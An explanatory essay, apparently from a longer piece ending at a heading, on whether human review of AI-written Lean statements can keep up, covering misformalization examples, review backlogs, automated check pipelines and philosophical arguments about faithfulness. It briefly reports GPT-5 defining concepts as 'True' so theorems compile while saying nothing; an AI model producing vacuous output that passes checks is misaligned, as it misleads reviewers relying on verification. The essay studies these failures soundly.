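# Whether human review of formal statements can keep up when AI writes most of them

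## What a proof checker leaves for someone to review

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language, and it checks every step of a proof. Several exist, but Lean has become the de facto standard for work with language models (Xie, Liu and Zhang, *MathlibPR*, 2026). Lean's main community library is Mathlib, and people review every addition to it. In July 2026 it held 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions, according to a university lecture, *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*.

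A *formal statement* is a claim written in Lean's language, together with the definitions it uses. Experts used to write these by hand, but language models now write a great many of them. Machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into formal statements, proofs or both is called *autoformalization*. Machine-written statements need much more human attention than machine-written proofs. Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to care if they are long and ugly. But Lean can't check whether a statement matches the original claim, because that claim is in English.

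### What the kernel certifies

*The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*, a tutorial for programmers from the software company LambdaClass, describes how Lean handles a theorem in two stages. The front end expands what the author typed, including calls to automated proof-finding routines, into one low-level proof term. The kernel, a small separate program, then checks whether that term proves the theorem under Lean's logical rules. Because the kernel does the whole check, nobody needs to trust the routines that produced the proof or the language model that called them. An author can still leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry` or declare a new axiom, but the command `#print axioms` reveals both.

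Lean's kernel cannot check whether a theorem statement correctly describes anything outside the file. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, tells users to separate the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means. It describes a series of increasingly strict checks. In the strictest, the user rebuilds the proof in a sandbox and can also run a second, independently developed checker on it. This check is for proofs that may be intended to mislead, among which the reference includes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Even this check still assumes, among other things, that whoever wrote the theorem statement made no mistake.

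A formal statement is *faithful* if it expresses what the author of the informal claim meant. A *misformalization* is a statement that Lean accepts as well formed but that is not faithful. Even very careful projects produce them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 problem statements in Lean, hosted by Google DeepMind, whose maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations so far.

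### Goldbach's conjecture with one symbol wrong

Goldbach's conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in number theory, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 8 = 3 + 5 and 20 = 7 + 13. Here are two attempts to write the conjecture in Lean, where `∀` means "for all", `∃` means "there exists", `∧` means "and", and `→` means "implies".

```
meant:    ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
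written:  ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → p + q = n
```

The upper line is the conjecture that for every even n above 2 there are numbers p and q such that p is prime and q is prime and p + q = n. The lower line replaces the last "and" with an arrow, so it means that there are numbers p and q such that *if* p and q are prime, then p + q = n. When spoken quickly, the two sound like the same statement.

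The lower line has a very short proof. For any n, it is enough to name two numbers p and q for which the "if … then" holds, and choosing 4 for both works. Since 4 is not prime, the condition "p and q are prime" fails, and in logic an implication whose condition fails is true whatever comes after the arrow. The proof never uses the hypothesis that n is even, so it would also work for n = 11 if that hypothesis were dropped, even though 11 is not the sum of two primes.

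A rewriting rule shows how the lower line loses the content of Goldbach's conjecture. UT Austin's logic course text *existentials in implications* rewrites "P implies Q" as "P is false or Q is true". Under this rule, the lower line means that there are two numbers that are not both prime, or that add up to n, which can be proved without number theory.

Lean would correctly accept the proof, and `#print axioms` would list nothing unusual. Comparator, a Lean tool that checks that a proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate file, would also pass it if that file contained the arrow. Someone could then announce a formally verified proof of Goldbach's conjecture, even though the theorem proved was a different one.

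On the Lean forum, Buzzard and Voss (2023) answered a newcomer who had tried to write out the conjecture and asked whether there was any way to check the attempt without asking a human. Voss gave the version with "and" and said there is generally no easy way to tell.

The opposite mistake has the same effect. *FormalRx* (2026), a paper on errors of meaning in autoformalization, includes a problem about n distinct positive integers. The Lean version should assume that whenever positions i and j differ, the integers at those positions differ. Instead, it assumes that for all i and j, both the positions and the integers differ. This fails when i equals j, so no list of integers satisfies the assumption and the theorem is vacuously true.

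### How a reviewer reads a formal statement

*Statement review* means comparing a formal statement and its definitions with the informal claim to decide whether the statement is faithful. The reviewer can ignore the proof, but the review is still slow, mostly because each part of a statement can be wrong in its own way.

A reviewer can sensibly start with the hypotheses, matching each one to a condition in the source, looking for missing conditions, and checking whether all of them can hold at once. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Without the hypothesis that the set is non-empty, the Lean version still looks fine but is false, because the empty set is compact and contains no point at which the function could attain a maximum. An error of this sort has a fair chance of coming to light, since every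 attempt at a proof will fail. Contradictory hypotheses are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. In an example from *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, Lean accepts a theorem that p is odd under the hypotheses that p is prime and that p = 4.

A reviewer also has to check the quantifiers: which variables range over all values, which only have to exist, what order they come in, and how much of the statement each one covers. In one *FormalRx* case, the original claim is that *some* k makes k·2ⁿ + 1 composite for every n, but the Lean version claims this for *every* k. *FormalMATH* (2025), a benchmark of formal problems, has a subtler case involving Euler's theorem that a prime p has the form x² + 3y² if and only if p = 3 or p leaves remainder 1 on division by 3. The faulty Lean version puts "there exist x and y" in front of the whole equivalence instead of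 only its left side. For p = 5, which leaves remainder 2, choosing x = y = 0 makes both sides false, so the equivalence is true. The Lean version therefore loses the half of Euler's theorem that excludes primes like 5. As in the Goldbach example, the error is an "exists" that covers a connective it should not.

Reviewers need to check number types separately. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction among them stops there, so 1 − 2 = 0. Mathlib also sets x/0 and log 0 to 0. In a textbook exercise that Lee, Hwang and colleagues translated for *LEAN-GAP* (2026), the student must show that $(1+p)^{p^{n-2}}$ is not congruent to 1 modulo $p^n$ for an odd prime $p$ and a positive integer $n$. When $n = 1$, Lean evaluates $n-2$ as 0, so for $p = 3$ the claim is that 4 is not congruent to 1 modulo 3, which is false. An automated prover found this counterexample, and the team added the condition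 $n \geq 2$, which the book had left out.

The conclusion of a proof can be true without being what someone needed to prove. LambdaClass gives the example of a sorting program, where a proof that the output list has the same length as the input doesn't show that the output is sorted.

The reviewer also has to check the definitions and notation a theorem uses. If there is any doubt about a theorem, the Lean Language Reference advises carefully investigating its statement and every definition it refers to, with special attention to custom notation. In practice, the reviewer opens each definition, then the definitions inside it, until reaching a library he or she trusts, usually Mathlib. Reading the names isn't enough, because a definition may not match its name. An early version of one entry in *Formal Conjectures* defined polynomials whose coefficients are all odd by requiring an odd coefficient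 at every index. No polynomial qualified, because the coefficients above a polynomial's degree are all zero, and zero is even. In its attempts at the textbook exercises of Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 defined a concept simply as `True` 14 times, which made every theorem about the concept empty even though the theorem itself looked normal.

Reviewers also have to check that a definition taken from Mathlib fits the problem. Erdős Problem 274 concerns whether a group can be split into several cosets (shifted copies of subgroups), all of different sizes. The first Lean version in *Formal Conjectures* used Mathlib's `Partition`, which for subgroups requires that the pieces together *generate* the group, whereas in the problem their union must *be* the group. Mathlib's definition was sound but did not fit. This is one reason people who build libraries worry more about definitions than about proofs.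 In *Autoformalization at scale* (Buran and Rothgang, 2026), a Lean forum thread that discussed why so few people extend Lean libraries by machine, Rothgang answered that definitions are the bottleneck and need human review and experimentation.

### What the reading costs

The best-documented recent attempt to do all this for a whole book is Lee and colleagues' textbook project. Its team of thirteen, made up of mathematicians with doctorates and advanced graduate students, set out to translate all 1,966 exercises in Dummit and Foote's *Abstract Algebra*, a standard graduate text, into Lean. Software converted the scanned pages to text, and language models wrote candidate Lean translations. Once the infrastructure was in place, neither step needed much human help.

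The third step is checking that each Lean statement matches its exercise. A contributor rewrites the exercise as a self-contained theorem, spelling out any notation or assumptions from the surrounding chapter, and writes the Lean version or corrects a machine-written one. Once an automatic test confirms that Lean can parse the result, a second author compares the English with the Lean. The two settle any disagreement before the exercise enters the collection. Lee and colleagues found this the most time-consuming and subtle part of the project, even though the material is standard.

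The numbers fit that account. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could retry whenever Lean reported an error, produced Lean code that compiled in full for 1,857 of the 1,966 exercises. Lee and colleagues had approved 430. Review does not explain the whole difference, since the project is unfinished and some exercises, such as those on straightedge-and-compass constructions, need concepts that are hard to set up in Lean. But the project plainly did not lack code that compiled. When Lee and colleagues had another language model grade Codex's files for meaning, it rated 51.2% of them faithful. They did not calibrate that grader against experts, so the figure is only a rough guide. They also quote a result from *FormalMATH*, where 60.7% of the statements that Lean had accepted failed the check on meaning.

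Lee and colleagues rank the steps by effort but give no time per statement, so a rough estimate of the total has to assume one. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*, a May 2025 survey by Weng, Du and colleagues, lists a single collection of 1,133,283 formal statements, drawn from earlier models' output and from synthetic data. That is four times the number of theorems in Mathlib more than a year later. If each statement took five minutes, one reader would need about 94,000 hours, or some 47 working years, to go through the collection once. The *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* page mentions a collection of 1.64 million for another system, Goedel-Prover.

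Nobody is going to read those collections, and it is not obvious that anybody should, because they are training material for provers, where a bad statement mostly wastes some computing time. The statements people will rely on do need a reader, and they are fewer but increasing fast. _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_ (2026) reports a machine formalization in quantum complexity theory that grew to 126,367 lines in 337 files between 7 March and 24 June 2026, or roughly 1,150 lines a day, with no `sorry` and no added axioms. Only some of those lines are statements and definitions, but a reviewer still has to find out which ones matter. In the *Formal Conjectures* collection, most recent submissions come from people who use AI tools, but a human reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant branch of mathematics still has to approve each one.

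Few people fit that description. Rothgang (2025), in *Scaling mathlib*, counted 28 maintainers who could merge changes into Mathlib and 49 members of its reviewers' group. By August 2025, according to *Growing Mathlib* (2025), about 1,500 proposed changes were open, more than fifty per maintainer, and the number was growing steadily. Some of these were waiting for the people who proposed them or for another change to be merged, not for a reviewer. In May 2026 Xie and colleagues still described review as the bottleneck on Mathlib's growth, and the blogger thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, attributed part of the growing backlog to AI coding tools. The backlog is the clearest public measure of how scarce expert attention is, but it overstates the queue for statement review alone, because Mathlib's reviewers also judge style, generality and whether a result belongs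 in the library.

Skipping the review causes problems later, because other people build on what is in a library. *The Faithfulness Gap* describes how a statement that is trivial because its quantifiers are in the wrong order can enter a library and then be cited in later work as a deep theorem.

People who work on the problem draw three conclusions. Some expect automated checks, including language models and pipelines built on them, to take over the review. Others hold that a human must still judge what a claim's author meant, however good the checks become. A third group thinks human review can survive if tools and conventions reduce how much anyone has to read.

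## The case that automated checks can replace human review

The argument for letting automated checks take over statement review doesn't depend on the checks being perfect. They only have to beat the human review that people can actually get. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Human reviewers accept unfaithful statements too.
2. Machine review is cheap, anyone can rerun it, and it keeps improving.
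3. Different checks catch different errors, so a stack of checks misses less than any one of them.
4. Experts have time to read only a small share of the formal statements that machines write, and the share is shrinking.
5. So beyond some volume, running the whole stack on every statement lets through fewer unfaithful ones than asking experts to read what they can.

A hypothetical example shows why this conclusion is appealing. Suppose machines write 10,000 statements, 2,000 of them unfaithful, and experts have time to review 1,000 chosen at random. Even if the experts made no mistakes, they would catch about 200 unfaithful statements and leave the other 1,800 unread. Automated checks that covered all 10,000 statements and missed 7% of the unfaithful ones would let through 140.

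But this comparison assumes that somebody accepts the 9,000 statements no expert has read. Mathlib doesn't accept unread work, so a shortage of reviewers there lengthens the queue but doesn't change the error rate. The argument is strongest where people will use machine-written statements whether or not anyone has read them, and much weaker for a library that can wait for review.

There is good evidence that respected collections contain unnoticed errors. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) ran automated checks over RLM25, a set of 617 pairs of informal and formal statements from six research-level formalization projects. Experts reviewed what the checks flagged and confirmed 205 defects, 21 in the informal source and the rest in the Lean. How many statements count as defective depends on how strict the standard is. *Fyan* (2026), which presents a system for formalizing whole documents,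 rechecked 300 benchmark statements under the rule that the Lean may differ from the text only by conversions a reader sees at a glance. Under that rule, 56 statements went from consistent to inconsistent, and none went the other way. Presumably some of the 56 had been mislabeled originally, and others failed only because the rule was stricter.

Machine review also improves without newer models. The project described in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) keeps a catalogue of loopholes that have let unfaithful statements through, and every later review must check for them. If the project finds that a review wrongly approved a statement, it also reverts everything built on that statement. A human team can keep a checklist too, but it doesn't have time to recheck every old statement each time the list grows. Developers can also test a translator without expert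 labels. *FaithformBench* (2026) alters correct statements to make them false, then tests whether the Lean versions are false too.

### What the checks do

The stacks that people have built draw on five kinds of check.

- Lean compiles the statement, which removes broken code but leaves misformalizations alone.
- An automated prover tries to prove the statement's negation, or to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses. Success means that the statement is false or empty, but failure proves nothing.
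- One model translates the Lean back into prose without seeing the original, and a judge compares the two texts. Because the translator doesn't know what the statement ought to mean, it has less opportunity to read the intended meaning into it.
- A model judge reads the original and the Lean side by side and gives a verdict on whether they match.
- A prover tries to show that two formal statements imply each other. BEq, the best-known test of this sort, needs a trusted reference statement. Where there is none, a second translation made independently can take its place, and agreement then counts for something only if the two don't share a mistake.

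Several 2026 systems combine these checks. The judge in *Beyond the Library* (2026) runs four verifications on each statement, two blind and two direct, with different models in each pair. In *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026), model reviewers compare each statement with its source before any proof search begins. Each reviewer starts in a fresh context, and a rejected statement is redrafted until a reviewer approves it.

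The third premise requires the checks to fail on different statements. *Fyan* measured this by running a structured audit and a single direct judgment by a model on the same 300 statements. Only the audit was right on 43 of them, and only the direct judge was right on 24. So neither check makes the other redundant, although the 24 may overstate the benefit of combining them. Some of those may be faithful statements that the audit wrongly rejected, and a combination that rejects whatever any one check rejects would still reject them. Adding checks in that way lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate.

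### What survived FormalMATH's filters

The 2025 benchmark *FormalMATH* shows that automated filters can save experts reading but still leave errors for them to find. Its team trained language models to translate competition and undergraduate problems into Lean, then ran the results through three filters before human review. Lean compiled 92.4% of the statements. Several general-purpose models, including o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then translated each statement back into English and compared it with the original problem. Keeping only the statements that every model approved left 32.7%. Finally, a prover tried to prove the negation of each remaining statement, and removing those it disproved left 30.1%.

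One of the statements rejected by the last filter was about numbers n greater than 1 such that, for any divisors k and l of n smaller than n, either 2k − l or 2l − k also divides n. According to the Lean version, the only such numbers are 6, 9 and 15. The prover found the counterexample n = 7. The only divisor of 7 smaller than 7 is 1, and 2·1 − 1 = 1 divides 7, so 7 has the property. The same reasoning works for every prime, so the Lean version probably left out a condition that excluded primes.

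Twelve experts, all at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medalists, read the statements that had compiled, received unanimous approval from several models and survived an attempted disproof. They accepted 72.09% of these statements, or 21.7% of the original pool, and so rejected more than a quarter of what had passed the automated checks. The abstract of *FormalMATH* presents the 72% as the share the pipeline retained before manual checking, but the stage-by-stage figures show that it is the share of filtered statements the experts accepted.

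The filters saved a lot of work, since the experts had to read only about a third of the statements that compiled. They finished in 22 days at $6.89 per statement. But nobody read the rejected statements, so we don't know how many faithful ones the filters threw away. The models' agreement rates are somewhat worrying. They unanimously approved about 30% of the high-school competition problems but only 4.63% of those from HardMath, a harder undergraduate-level source. Either nearly all the translations of those problems were bad, or the judges could not follow them.

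This stack used 2024 models as judges, so its 28% rejection rate is a poor guide to what such a stack can do now.

### Mei and Douglas's mechanical checks

The October 2026 method of Mei and Douglas is a better guide. They are formalizing the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, an online reference from the US standards institute NIST that lists thousands of formulas for special functions such as the gamma function. Their title promises to go beyond the model judge, but the method keeps the judge and adds checks that don't rest on a model's opinion. Each formula goes through these steps:

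1. An agent writes the formula as a Lean statement without a proof. It uses a shared stock of definitions in which each special function has exactly one definition, and the statement starts out marked as unverified.
2. A model (GPT-5.5 in the published tests) reads the Lean and the source side by side and calls the statement faithful, divergent or uncertain.
3. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the Lean with its comments removed and puts it into plain English. GPT-5.5 compares this English with the source formula and with a list of conditions that the source states earlier in the text. The statement goes forward only if both verdicts are "faithful".
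4. A program translates the Lean statement into calls to mpmath, a Python library for high-precision numerical work. It picks sample points in the stated domain and compares the two sides of the formula there. If they disagree, the failure overrides the models' approval.
5. Once an agent has proved the theorem, another program tests for emptiness. It tries trivial one-step proofs. It also replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the same proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, and the likeliest reason is that the hypotheses contradict each other.

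The last step would catch the theorem from the university lecture that assumed p is prime and p = 4, but it would probably miss the Goldbach statement with the misplaced arrow. Its hypotheses are consistent, and its proof, which names 4 twice, would not work for a different conclusion. Numerical sampling would not expose the error either, because the statement is true. Unless a one-step proof happened to work, only the models in steps 2 and 3 could keep the statement from being labeled "verified".

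When a statement fails, an agent repairs simple faults such as a wrong sign or a missing premise, logs the correction and reruns the checks. Everything else goes into a file, which an auditing agent sorts before people review it. Mei and Douglas leave several decisions to people: which conventions a definition should follow, how to handle conditions that the source implies but doesn't list, and any hard case where they don't trust the model's judgment. If the source contains a misprint, only a human expert can mark a statement as verified despite a failed check.

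The paper's headline measure is the share of accepted statements that are wrong. Its counts also give the miss rate and the false alarm rate, taking each test set's own labels as the truth:

| Test set | Miss rate, full method | Miss rate, GPT-5.5 alone | False alarm rate, full method | False alarm rate, GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-function formulas from the project itself | 1.7% | 9.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
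| Graduate-level problems (Beyond Compilation) | 2.8% | 9.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| Undergraduate problems (ProofNet) | 6.9% | 12.7% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The full method misses fewer wrong statements than GPT-5.5 on every set, but it also raises false alarms, flagging nearly half of the correct special-function formulas. Mei and Douglas chose to err in this direction and rely on the auditing agents to handle the extra work. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), the source of the graduate-level set, found that its own automated criterion also erred toward rejecting correct statements. Human reviewers almost always agreed when the criterion accepted a statement, but of 74 rejected statements that had compiled, they judged 16 to be faithful.

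The lowest miss rate comes from the project's own formulas. It deserves some discounting because that set consists of errors from the project's history and artificial errors modeled on them, so the designers already knew the kinds of mistake the checks had to catch. ProofNet is a fairer test of how well the method works elsewhere, and there it misses roughly half as many errors as a single model. The mechanical checks also contribute less than the paper's title suggests. The models raised 203 of the 208 flags on ProofNet and 367 of the 373 on RLM25. Numerical sampling can't test many statements, such as those about limits or infinite sums, and the placeholder test needs a finished proof.

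Where the numerical check does apply, it is very accurate. In the graduate-level set it flagged 41 statements that carried the label "correct", and experts found a real defect in every one. Most of the defects were in the original problem, though, and the Lean had copied them faithfully. One problem concerns a function f that is holomorphic near the closed unit disk, with f(0) ≠ 0. Let $T_m$ be the Taylor polynomial of f at 0, that is, the part of its power series up to $z^m$. The problem claims that some constant C satisfies

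$$\left|1-\frac{T_m(z)}{f(0)}\right|\le C\,|z|^{m+1}$$

for every m and every z in the disk. Take $f(z)=e^z$ and m = 1. Then $T_1(z)=1+z$ and f(0) = 1, so the left side is |z|, and |z| ≤ C|z|² fails for small enough z whatever C is. Every model judge in the comparison had passed this statement. It was right to, if the question was whether the Lean matched the text. The numerical check answers a different question, namely whether the statement is true. A false statement deserves a flag either way, but a true statement that differs from its source will pass.

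The emptiness check also caught an error the model judges missed, but the error was already known. The Fresnel integral C(z) has infinitely many zeros in the first quadrant of the complex plane, and the NIST reference lists them by increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed a list of all of them by increasing *real part*. No such list can exist, because some zeros have positive real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none has the smallest real part. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory and the theorem was empty. All the model judges accepted it, and only the emptiness check caught it in the comparison. But a review of the proof had already found this contradiction, and Mei and Douglas built the check in response. Adding checks this way is a good way to keep a known error from getting through again, but this result is weaker evidence that the stack will catch unfamiliar errors.

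So far the project has stated 1,326 of the reference's 8,833 numbered equations in Lean. It has complete proofs for 1,142 of them and has marked 641 as "verified". In the chapter on the hypergeometric function, agents have proved 157 statements and the checks have cleared 52. Agents are proving statements faster than the checks are clearing them, even though the checking tools were built for this purpose and a computer can evaluate the formulas.

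### Archives that don't wait for human readers

Two Lean archives already work roughly this way, with automated checks in place of human review. The more radical is LeanFrontier, an open library of machine-generated mathematics built on Mathlib. According to its page, "Nobody reads the mathematics before it lands." A program decides whether to accept each submission. It rejects any use of `sorry`, custom axioms and axioms outside a fixed list, then checks for duplicates of existing theorems and for trivial results, and replays the proofs through the kernel. If the submitter is on an approved list, an accepted contribution is merged automatically. Otherwise, a maintainer merges it based on the program's decision.

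Contributors to LeanFrontier can also submit conjectures, which need no proof. The program quickly tries to prove or disprove each one automatically, so that nobody can fill the library with easily settled questions. It also limits how many unresolved conjectures a contributor may hold for each theorem they have added to the library. The page doesn't give the library's size or an error rate.

It isn't obvious what an error rate would measure in this library, because most of its theorems have no source text that they must match. But faithfulness matters again as soon as someone relies on a theorem's name or description, and the page describes no check that would stop a contributor from giving the name `goldbach` to a theorem that isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

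In *Lean Pool*, Ilin (2026) complains that Mathlib still grows only linearly because of its strict human review. His archive accepts finished formalizations of named, known results, whether people or machines wrote them. A project may not contain `sorry` or any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, and it must pass Mathlib's linters, programs that check code for style and common faults. It also needs a card that names its authors and source and pairs each main result with an informal statement. The rules then call for a language model to review the submission, and maintainers oversee the merge.

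On 21 September 2026 the archive held 211 projects and about 3.2 million lines of Lean. AI had written the proofs in 102 projects, people in 70, and both in the other 39. By 27 November, Lean Pool's *lean-pool* page listed 406 projects and almost 14.9 million lines, an average of more than 170,000 new lines a day. Most of those lines are presumably proofs, but human review on Mathlib's model could not have kept up with even the statements and definitions.

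Ilin reports more about how the model reviewer behaved than most such projects do, but the evidence is still thin. The review service left nearly 300 reports, most of them approvals. Where it reviewed the same submission more than once, it gave the same verdict in 37 of 69 pairs of reports. The submissions had often changed between reviews, and sometimes the model had too. No pair covers an identical version, so these figures don't show whether machine review is repeatable. Verdicts may have changed because the reviewer was inconsistent or because the submissions improved. Nobody independently labeled the verdicts as right or wrong, so a miss rate can't be calculated.

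Machine review is not always cheap. The original service limited how much of a submission the model read, and its median report cost 20 cents. The redesigned service split large submissions into portions and worked through them, and the median of its six priced reports was about $89 at list prices. The maintainers had switched it off by 21 September. In late November, Lean Pool's page still required a model's review for entry, but described it as a review "of fit and significance". These figures come from a paper that, according to its disclaimer, has one page written by a person and was otherwise produced almost entirely by AI.

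### What the projects claim for themselves

None of these sources claims that human review is unnecessary. *FormalMATH* presents its filters as a way to spend less on experts, who still read every statement that remains. Mei and Douglas claim the lowest rate of wrong acceptances among the methods they tested, but they insist on human approval at every stage. LeanFrontier certifies that its theorems meet mechanical rules. Lean Pool is meant to be a formal counterpart to arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, and people don't take an arXiv posting as a sign that a referee has checked the work.

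Other projects label AI work just as carefully. Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, adds an AI review of whether each formal statement fairly represents the informal one. According to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), Palomar tells readers in its policy that this is not expert review. Tau Ceti, a library that AI agents write by following human roadmaps, treats machine-written definitions as untrusted at first.

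*CausalSmith* (2026), a system that automates research in causal inference, comes closest to the stronger thesis. Its agents check that each Lean statement is neither stronger nor weaker than the intended claim. When every proof is done, two independent models recheck all the statements without reference to the earlier review. The paper calls this the point "where the pipeline guarantees faithfulness". "Guarantees" is too strong, because the check consists of models reading the statements. In Mei and Douglas's tests, a single strong model missed around one wrong statement in ten, and several checks combined still missed some.

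By contrast, *M2F* (2026), which formalizes whole textbooks and papers, lets models sort the statements but accepts only a human expert's audit against the source as a check on faithfulness. Its reason is that reviewing models can share the failures of the model that wrote the statements. If they do, the third premise fails where it matters most. Yet in the version of the project that the paper reports, the expert audit led to no changes in the statements, so a supporter of automation can fairly question what the audit added.

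## The case that a human must judge what was meant

Much of the case against machine reviewers is about how many errors they miss, and better models could weaken it. They would not satisfy people who think that deciding what a claim meant is a person's job however accurate the machines become. These people rely on four arguments, which often run together:

- No proof can show that a formal text matches an informal idea, because a proof needs both sides to be formal.
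- Anything that checks faithfulness does so by some standard, and someone has to check the standard.
- The person who asked a question fixes what it meant, with an authority that no reader of the text has.
- Someone has to answer for a claim.

The conclusion that a human must judge what was meant could mean that a person must read every formal statement, that a person must make the final judgment on some of them, or only that a person must have set the goal. None of the four arguments alone shows that a person must read every statement.

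### A proof needs both sides to be formal

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traced it to small proofs by Alan Turing, in 1948, and John von Neumann. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification would fail.

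Most of their paper is about how people come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people paraphrase, generalize and use it, until the theorem counts as established. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would do any of this for a 20,000-line verification, so it could never earn the same trust. They also raise a purely logical objection. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other, and that transition "must necessarily be informal".

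A Lean proof relates formal statements to each other, so it can't show that a statement matches the idea in a mathematician's head. Even a proof that two formal statements are equivalent doesn't show that they mean the same thing, since any two proved theorems imply each other, however unrelated they are. For example, the Goldbach statement with the misplaced arrow is provable, so anyone who proved Goldbach's conjecture could also prove that the faulty statement and the correct one are equivalent.

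This argument is right, but it applies equally to people and machines. A mathematician who reads the Lean next to the English and decides that they match has made a judgment without proving it, and so has a language model that does the same job. If the lack of a proof disqualified the model, it would disqualify her too. The conclusion that a person must judge also requires that people make these judgments better than models do, which is a question for measurement. The argument does rule out a program that certifies faithfulness the way Lean's kernel certifies proofs.

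The philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument nine years later. In *Program verification* (1988) he held that algorithms can be proved correct deductively because they are logical structures, but that programs cannot, because they are causal models of those structures. He concluded that a completely reliable general method for guaranteeing how programs perform was not even a theoretical possibility. If this means that nobody can verify a program at all, it is easy to refute. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, observed that if a specification is logically equivalent to `True`, a single inference proves that a program meets it. That refutation also shows how little a proof establishes when the specification is empty, as with the definitions GPT-5 filled in with `True`. In a later online post, Fetzer said he had always allowed that program verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics,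 which is a milder position than his title suggests.

Fetzer's gap lies between a program on paper and a program running on a physical machine, so it has little bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. The replies to him are more useful here than his argument. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise agreed that there is usually no way to prove that a mathematical model fits the thing it models. He answered that the same is true throughout applied mathematics, and that people can still have good evidence of a fit and be justified in relying on it. He warned against the "Fallacy of Identification", which is forgetting that the model and the thing are different. Someone who concludes that an English claim is proved because a Lean theorem is proved commits this fallacy.

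Brian Cantwell Smith was less relaxed about the gap than Barwise. Ladkin reports his view that there is as yet no theory of how a model relates to the real world. But people test models against the world without such a theory. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks Fetzer's argument is valid only against someone who would give up testing once a program had been verified. His example is seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions are all fully verified. Its developers still test it, partly to confirm that the interface they verified is the one they intended.

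Reviewers can do the same with a formal statement by trying it on particular cases, as Mei and Douglas's numerical sampling does. This too is evidence, and it can miss errors. Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Similarly, the textbook exercise failed only at n = 1.

### Kreisel's reply

De Millo and colleagues open their paper with a challenge from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. He asks how someone who offers him a precise definition of logical correctness would show that it is the same as his vague feeling for it. He adds that "intuition is the final authority."

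Georg Kreisel, another logician, had already answered this for Rosser's own example in "Informal rigour and completeness proofs" (1967). Dean and Kurokawa (2021) quote him at length and reconstruct his method in *On the methodology of informal rigour*. For Kreisel, formal rigour means setting out rules and checking that a derivation follows them, which is roughly what Lean's kernel does. It doesn't help anyone choose the rules or the notions. For that he wanted informal rigour, in which one analyzes an intuitive notion as precisely as possible, writes down the properties it evidently has, and then uses ordinary mathematics to work out what follows. He was willing to call the result "philosophical proof".

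His best example concerns arguments in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Informally, such an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever its names and predicates stand for. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets out how Kreisel traps this notion between two exact ones:

1. If an argument has a derivation in a standard proof system, it is valid, because every rule of the system preserves truth.
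2. If an argument is valid, nobody can reinterpret it as being about the natural numbers in a way that makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Any such reinterpretation would be a counterexample.
3. By a theorem of logic, every argument without a counterexample in the natural numbers has a derivation.

So every derivable argument is valid, every valid argument lacks a numerical counterexample, and every argument that lacks a numerical counterexample is derivable. All three descriptions apply to the same arguments, so the informal notion of validity has an exact boundary.

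The method also works on simpler notions, such as a list of numbers being "in order". Surely a list is in order if each entry is no larger than any later entry. And surely, if a list is in order, each entry is no larger than the next. It is easy to prove, and Lean can check, that if each entry is no larger than the next, then each is no larger than any later entry. So every definition that respects both judgments picks out exactly the same lists.

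But somebody might have meant that the numbers must strictly increase. That person would reject the opening judgment, because 2, 2, 3 passes the test but isn't in order by their meaning. Smith makes this point about Kreisel's own example, the everyday idea of validity. That idea doesn't settle whether "the cup contains some water" validly implies "the cup contains some H₂O molecules", or whether the premises have to be relevant to the conclusion. The squeeze can begin only after someone has sharpened the idea in one of several possible directions.

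Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a post to a foundations of mathematics mailing list, adds that only the part of a squeezing argument about precise notions is mathematical. To reach a conclusion about the informal notion, someone has to affirm that the precise notions bound it, and that affirmation isn't mathematics.

Chow is right, so Kreisel doesn't refute De Millo and colleagues, but Kreisel does show that an informal step needn't be a hunch. Instead of one large judgment ("this definition is correct"), the reviewer makes two small ones, each plain enough for an outsider to dispute, and a proof establishes the rest. Few definitions in a Lean library are likely to have their own squeezing argument. A weaker version is nearly always possible, in which the reviewer lists properties the definition ought to have and a Lean proof shows that it has them. This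 catches every definition that lacks a listed property, but no others. A model could draw up the list and affirm the two judgments about ordered lists. Kreisel's method shows what good judgment looks like here, but it doesn't require the judge to be human.

### Who checks the standard

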